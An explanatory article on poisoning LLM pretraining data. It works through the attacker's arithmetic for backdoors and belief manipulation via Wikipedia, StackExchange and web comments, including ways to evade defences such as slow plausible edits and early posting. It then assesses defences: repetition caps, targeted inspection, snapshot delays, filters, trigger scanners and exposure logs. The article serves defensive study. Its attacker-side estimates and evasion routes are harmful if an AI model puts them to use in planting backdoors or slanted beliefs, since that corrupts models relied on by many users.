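A simple backdoor needs a fairly small number of documents, so it benefits most from repetition. With six passes over the source, as few as 42 documents might be enough. An attacker could plausibly place that many on a question-and-answer site or even Wikipedia, but the strange trigger and gibberish used in the experiment would stand out on both, while a neglected web page may have nobody to notice them.

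More complicated backdoors can need far more poisoned documents than an attacker could hide in a curated source. Hu and colleagues used 500,000 documents to poison 0.1% of their data. Even if training made six passes over Wikipedia, an attacker would need about 83,000 poisoned articles to produce as many exposures. Hu and colleagues' largest model still showed a weak effect at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. With six passes, that would take about 420 articles, which is less far-fetched, but the effect would be much weaker.

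An attacker may gain more from such a backdoor in larger models. When the trigger resembled ordinary text and 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the backdoor's success rate after post-training was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in commercial models.

### Belief manipulation

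Wikipedia's volunteers may accept a plausible claim. If they do, the probability that it enters a dataset built from a later snapshot is close to 1, about 15 times the estimated probability for an edit that they eventually undo.

An attacker would struggle to produce enough exposures. In the experiments by Graf and colleagues, the lowest dose for the largest model was about 10,400 exposures to short questions and answers, which left a shift of only 2.3 percentage points in the model's preference after post-training. An attacker would need about 1,600 lasting Wikipedia edits to produce that many exposures in Comma, or about 15,000 edits in Olmo 3.

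By comparison, the animal welfare volunteers studied by Brazilek and colleagues edited 115 articles. Even if every edit had promoted the same claim, the edits would have produced about 740 exposures in Comma and 78 in Olmo 3. An attacker posting comments would need to try about 264,000 web pages that accept them, if each surviving page were used once. Either route would require a very large campaign to produce a shift of about two points.

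Larger models also seem to lose more of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, though the two teams used different models, post-training data and measures of success.

Poisoning that changes a model's beliefs could still affect more people than a backdoor, because it needs no trigger. Graf and colleagues also warn that poison could more easily make up a large share of the web text in a language with little text online, so that language's web pages and Wikipedia both deserve attention.

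### When the mixture is secret

If a builder does not publish its mixture, an attacker cannot calculate *E* and has to guess it from other models. The documented factors for Wikipedia range from 0.68 to nearly 13, so the same edit could produce 19 times as many exposures in one model as in another. The inclusion probability is also uncertain, since the attacker does not know which snapshot or filters the builder used.

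This uncertainty makes widely used sources more attractive than sources that only some builders repeat. Suppose a secret mixture is equally likely to resemble Comma or the main stage of Olmo 3. StackExchange would average about 3.2 passes (6.3 if the mixture resembles Comma, none if it resembles Olmo 3), and Wikipedia about 3.5 (6.4 or 0.68). The averages are similar, but there would be a 50% chance that the mixture had no StackExchange pool to poison.

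An attacker also can't reliably predict which sources a builder will favour from its previous model. In the largest late-stage mixture for OLMo 2, Wikipedia and Wikibooks got four passes. For Olmo 3's late stage, the same institute replaced that text with 3 billion tokens of questions and answers generated from Wikipedia passages. It also added 5.9 billion tokens of questions based on Reddit posts and comments, almost 6% of the mixture. Reddit was not a separate source in the main stage, so someone who knew only that stage's mixture would have missed this source, which anyone can post to.

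Keeping the data mixture secret gives a builder only limited protection. An attacker can benefit from repetition without knowing the repetition factor, and can see which sites accept text from strangers without knowing anything about the model. Graf and colleagues warn that published filters could help an attacker, but in their own test, access to those filters did not significantly improve a comment's chances. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from working out which sources most need checking.

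## What can dataset builders do about it?

Dataset builders have the most control over repetition, because they set it themselves. They can limit how often the model trains on any one document and inspect the most repeated documents most closely. They can also lower the chance that poison gets into the data, mainly by waiting before using new text and taking more care with text that strangers can add. Automatic filters are a weaker defence, because they let through much of the poison that reads like ordinary text. All of these measures work poorly against plausible edits made slowly.

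### Capping repetition

A lower cap on repetition forces an attacker to place more documents. To produce 250 exposures, an attacker would need 36 poisoned pages at Olmo 3's cap of seven passes and 125 at Beam's cap of about two, if every repeat counts as a full exposure. Favouring their best pages still gave Beam's builders a benefit equivalent to about 10% more computing power, so a builder can set a low cap and keep some of the benefit of repetition.

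Builders could also set lower caps on repetition for sources that outsiders can add to. Comma's mixture repeated StackExchange's 22 billion tokens to supply 140 billion. With a cap of two passes, StackExchange would have supplied 44 billion, and the builders would have had to find nearly a tenth of their training text elsewhere. They had enough unused patent text to fill the gap, but had chosen to use patents sparingly.

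A cap on each source does not limit copies in other sources or machine-written versions of the same text. To limit the total number of copies and rewrites, a builder would have to give every original document an identifier and attach it to each one. Even then, a cap would not stop an attacker who can place 250 different documents.

### Inspecting the most repeated text first

Close inspection takes a lot of resources, so builders have to ration it. Suppose a team can check 100 billion tokens from Olmo 3's code and web pools. Code makes up 1.7% of the two pools combined, so dividing the checking by pool size would give code 1.7 billion tokens. But code supplied 8.3% of the tokens the model trained on from these pools, so dividing the checking by exposures would give code 8.3 billion.

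An attacker would need about 84 poisoned code files to get 250 exposures at code's repetition factor of 3.0, or about 455 average web pages at the crawl's factor of 0.55. The table shows the chance that the team would check at least one of the poisoned documents.

| How the team splits its checking | Code checked | Web checked | Chance of checking one of 84 code files | Chance of checking one of 455 web pages |
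|---|---|---|---|---|
| By pool size | 1.2% | 1.2% | 64% | 99.6% |
| By exposures | 6.1% | 1.1% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Code only | 73% | 0% | Nearly 100% | 0% |

Dividing checks between code and web data according to how often the model trains on each makes the code much safer and the web data only slightly less safe. Checking only the code would leave the web data open to poisoning by any attacker who guessed that it was unchecked.

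These figures assume that the team recognises every poisoned document it checks. If it recognised only a quarter of them, its chance of catching at least one of the code files would be 22% with a split by pool size and 72% with a split by exposures. Finding one poisoned document can be enough to find the rest if they share a trigger or an author, but it may not help much in finding claims that were written separately.

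Source averages are still too coarse, because a web page that the model trains on seven times deserves more attention than a code file it trains on three times. A simple solution is to draw the sample from the finished training data instead of the pools. A document that appears seven times is then about seven times as likely to be picked, even if its copies came from different sources. But the team can't start until it has settled the mixture, and it has to sample again if the weights change.

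### Waiting before using new text

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to Wikipedia's snapshots. The first is to copy the articles in a random order, so that an attacker can't predict when each one will be copied. They estimated that editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism on English Wikipedia. If Wikimedia spread the copying randomly over 24 hours, an edit that lasted 2.5 hours would be live for about a tenth of the copying period. By their estimate, this would protect 89.5% of articles from random malicious edits. It would add little time, since making the English snapshot already took nearly a day.

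Randomising wouldn't necessarily make things worse, even though the remaining 10.5% is higher than the estimated 6.5% of articles that an attacker could alter under the existing system. The 6.5% is a deliberately cautious minimum, while the 10.5% depends on an average that a few long-lasting edits push up. The 10.5% also assumes that attackers don't use extra accounts to restore their edits.

The second proposal is for Wikimedia to hold each snapshot before release and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as much vandalism as waiting five minutes. Wikimedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text. The delay hardly matters to a builder who may use the snapshot for years.

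Neither change stops an edit that survives the waiting period. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could choose articles with few active editors, or make gradual edits that look valid to human reviewers. A longer wait gives people more time to notice such edits, but they may still miss ones that are plausible enough.

Model builders could also introduce a delay themselves. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so they could leave out any text added in the month before the snapshot, though they would lose a month of genuine updates.

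Olmo 3 uses a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, which illustrates the effects of a much longer delay, although its builders don't present their choice as a security measure. Later edits can't affect the copy, but its information is out of date. The web crawl can supply newer facts, but it is also easier for outsiders to add to. Any poison already in the copy stays there, though researchers have had years to look for it.

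### Being careful with text from strangers

On the wider web, builders can't rely on volunteers to correct a page before it goes into a dataset. Graf and colleagues suggest three other precautions but didn't test any of them.

Dataset builders could separate comments from the rest of a page, then remove them or put them through stricter filters. Most filters judge the whole page, so a malicious comment can get into the training data because the article above it is good. This would lose some useful discussion, and it wouldn't work well on forums, where the comments are the main content.

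The second is to consider provenance, meaning where a text came from and who could have changed it. Builders could give less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account. They wouldn't have to discard these pages, since using them only once would remove the extra risk from upsampling. But this precaution misses anything a site's owner writes, including propaganda from the Pravda network.

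The third option is to compare successive crawls and flag pages where new comments have appeared. That would catch a sudden campaign on old pages, but it would also flag every active discussion. It can't help with a page that the crawler has visited only once, and an attacker could evade it by posting long before the builder collects the data.

Website owners can help too, by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. Graf and colleagues found that 85% of pages with comments used the publishing software WordPress, so stricter default settings in WordPress could protect a large part of the web.

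Carlini and colleagues also mention the option of trusting content only if it appears on many different sites. An attacker would then have to alter many sites, but builders would lose facts that only one site reports. The rule could also favour propaganda networks that publish the same article on hundreds of sites.

Builders also need to know that nobody has altered a dataset since its makers checked it. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. Six of the ten image datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now publish hashes. When a dataset consists of links, checking hashes can discard a lot of harmless data. In one case, 2.9 million images were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a strict check would have thrown out the other 1.8 million, even those that had only been resized. Text datasets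 that builders download as complete files don't have this problem. But a matching hash shows only that a file is unchanged, so it offers no protection if the original contained poison.

### How well do filters catch poison?

Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall, which is the share of the poison that a filter finds, because so few documents are enough for an attack. Repetition makes this harder. If an attacker places *n* documents in a source with repetition factor *r*, and an attack needs *D* exposures, a filter has to find more than

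1 − *D* / (*n* × *r*)

of them. With 500 poisoned documents and a threshold of 250 exposures, the filter has to find more than half if the builder uses the source once, but about 92% if the builder uses it six times.

Ordinary quality filters are far from enough to remove poisoned content. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested several on the output of Poison Fountain, a service that website owners use to feed AI crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Human reviewers found defects in about two thirds of the sample they checked. The table compares the share of this output that passed four public filtering pipelines with the share of unfiltered GitHub code or Common Crawl pages that passed.

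| Pipeline | Poison Fountain output kept | Unfiltered real data kept |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The code filters removed almost none of the bad code. The comparison for text is less fair because only 28% of the unfiltered web pages were in English. DCLM rejected nearly all the poison, but it also rejected 98.8% of a sample from FineWeb, so its high rejection rate was not specific to poison.

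The quality scores are more worrying for builders who repeat their best pages. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. A builder who used such scores to decide what to repeat could repeat the poison more than ordinary pages.

Common Crawl has already collected some of this material. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from Poison Fountain and two similar tools in its data for the first half of 2026. They didn't train a model on the tools' output, so its effect is unknown. The code result also assumes that somebody uploads the code to a public repository.

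One recommendation is to check whether the content is correct, but this is difficult to automate. Only 3% of the bad code tried to load a software library that the checker couldn't find, compared with 10% of the real code in The Stack, so a filter based on that test would remove a larger share of the good code than of the bad. Six language models asked to find the defects agreed poorly to moderately with the human reviewers, who agreed closely with each other. Listing known poisoning services would take less work, since people had announced all three tools on Reddit, but a list would miss attackers who don't announce their tools.

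Detectors built specifically for poison have mixed results, and most tests use something other than pretraining data:

- *RAGuard* (2026) tested a text classifier on documents for a search tool. In one collection it found 23% of the poison, and its precision implies that it flagged about 4% of the clean documents. In another it found about half but flagged roughly a quarter of the clean ones.
- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors that look for unusual text. In most settings they found no poisoned examples at all.
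- *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for pairs of images and captions. When its makers ran it on data with no poison, it removed 5% to 10% of examples from single sources and 20% from a mixture of sources.

When a filter wrongly removes clean documents from an upsampled source and the builder keeps the same mixture weight, training repeats the remaining documents more often, including any poison the filter missed. Removing 20% of a clean pool raises its repetition factor by 25%. In the second *RAGuard* collection, the classifier would remove about half the poisoned documents but reduce exposures to poison by only about 30%. Builders should lower a source's weight when they filter it.

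Some poison may be impossible to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) hid a preference in fine-tuning data that looked harmless. The preference survived all 11 data defences they tried, including a language model given a full description of the attack. Rewriting every answer did not reliably remove it either. However, most of their datasets contained only poisoned examples, and the attack's success depended on the poisoned share rather than the number of examples. An outsider would struggle to reach such a share in pretraining data.

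### Finding poison after training

If poison gets through, builders can still look for its effects in the finished model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, which tries to reconstruct backdoor triggers, detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

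The scanner generates text from the model and relies on the model having memorised some of the poison. This works less well when the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. In a test for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 generated texts was related to the planted topic. *ToxScreen* (2026) describes a different method that tries many possible triggers. This method ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases and could identify topic triggers only as a general category.

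Upsampling might make backdoors easier for scanners to find, because models memorise repeated text more strongly, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does. These scanners look for triggers, so they would miss a slanted claim that works without one.

Once someone notices a bad behaviour, a log of exposures can help trace its source. For each document, the log would record where it came from, when the builder collected it, and how many times the model trained on it, including copies and rewrites. Investigators could search the training data for the trigger or claim, then use the log to add up the exposures. Suppose they find 60 suspicious posts that the model trained on six times each and 60 web pages, also suspicious, that it trained on once each. The posts account for 360 exposures and the pages for 60, so the posts are the more likely cause. Investigators could then look for other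 text from the same accounts and warn other builders who used the same source.

A basic log of each document's identifier and how many times the model saw it would take little storage. Olmo 3's training mixture had about 4 billion documents, so at 12 bytes per document the log would take less than 50 gigabytes. Recording when each exposure happened would take more space, but would let researchers compare saved versions of the model from before and after an exposure. Keeping these records during training is easier than recreating them later. Even the mixture that the Allen Institute released for Olmo 3 is a reconstruction of what the model trained on.

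A log shows what the model trained on, but not which document caused the behaviour. Methods for tracing this have had very different results in fine-tuning experiments. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in finding poisoned examples among 5,000, given a prompt that triggered the backdoor. In a harder test in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), one method found 49% of the poison, while several others did about as well as random selection, which found 11%. Removing the examples picked by the better method and retraining cut the attack's success rate from about 81% to 57% on average, with large differences between runs. Tracing would probably be harder still in pretraining, which involves billions of documents.

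Researchers could test scanners and tracing methods on models whose poisoned data has a known source and number of exposures. Two open projects provide such models. *Apertus* (2025) included 50 harmless poisoned conversations twice each in its pretraining data and published them, so outsiders know that the model had 100 exposures. *Gaperon* (2025) describes models that switch language after a planted trigger. Each poisoned sample appeared once in training, and the switch worked at least 89% of the time in the smallest model and at least 98% in the larger ones.

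### Should builders publish their mixtures?

If builders publish their mixture weights, attackers can see which sources are repeated, but this may not change what they do. In the earlier example, a secret mixture is equally likely to resemble Comma's or Olmo 3's. If we ignore moderators, a StackExchange post would average about 2.9 exposures, because there is an even chance of Comma's 6.3 passes and about 7% of posts would fail Comma's language filter. A Wikipedia edit would average only about 0.2, so an attacker would choose StackExchange without seeing the weights. Seeing them would change the choice only if the mixture resembled Olmo 3's, and would raise the average number of exposures by less than 1%.

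Disclosure could help an attacker more if it revealed a source that nobody expected, such as the Reddit posts in Olmo 3's late training. It would also help the attacker work out how many poisoned documents to place. For similar reasons, Graf and colleagues warn that models with fully open data may be easier to target.

If builders also published pool sizes and token counts, auditors could see which open sources a builder repeats most and check them first. The owners of those sites would learn that a bad post could have more influence than they thought.

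A builder can reduce the risk by publishing the figures after training, when attackers can use them only against later models with similar mixtures. The builder can also keep some details private, such as the dates of future snapshots, and show the full exposure log only to trusted auditors. Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing each dataset's hashes so that everyone can check that they received the same data. The hashes would not reveal how often a builder repeats each source.
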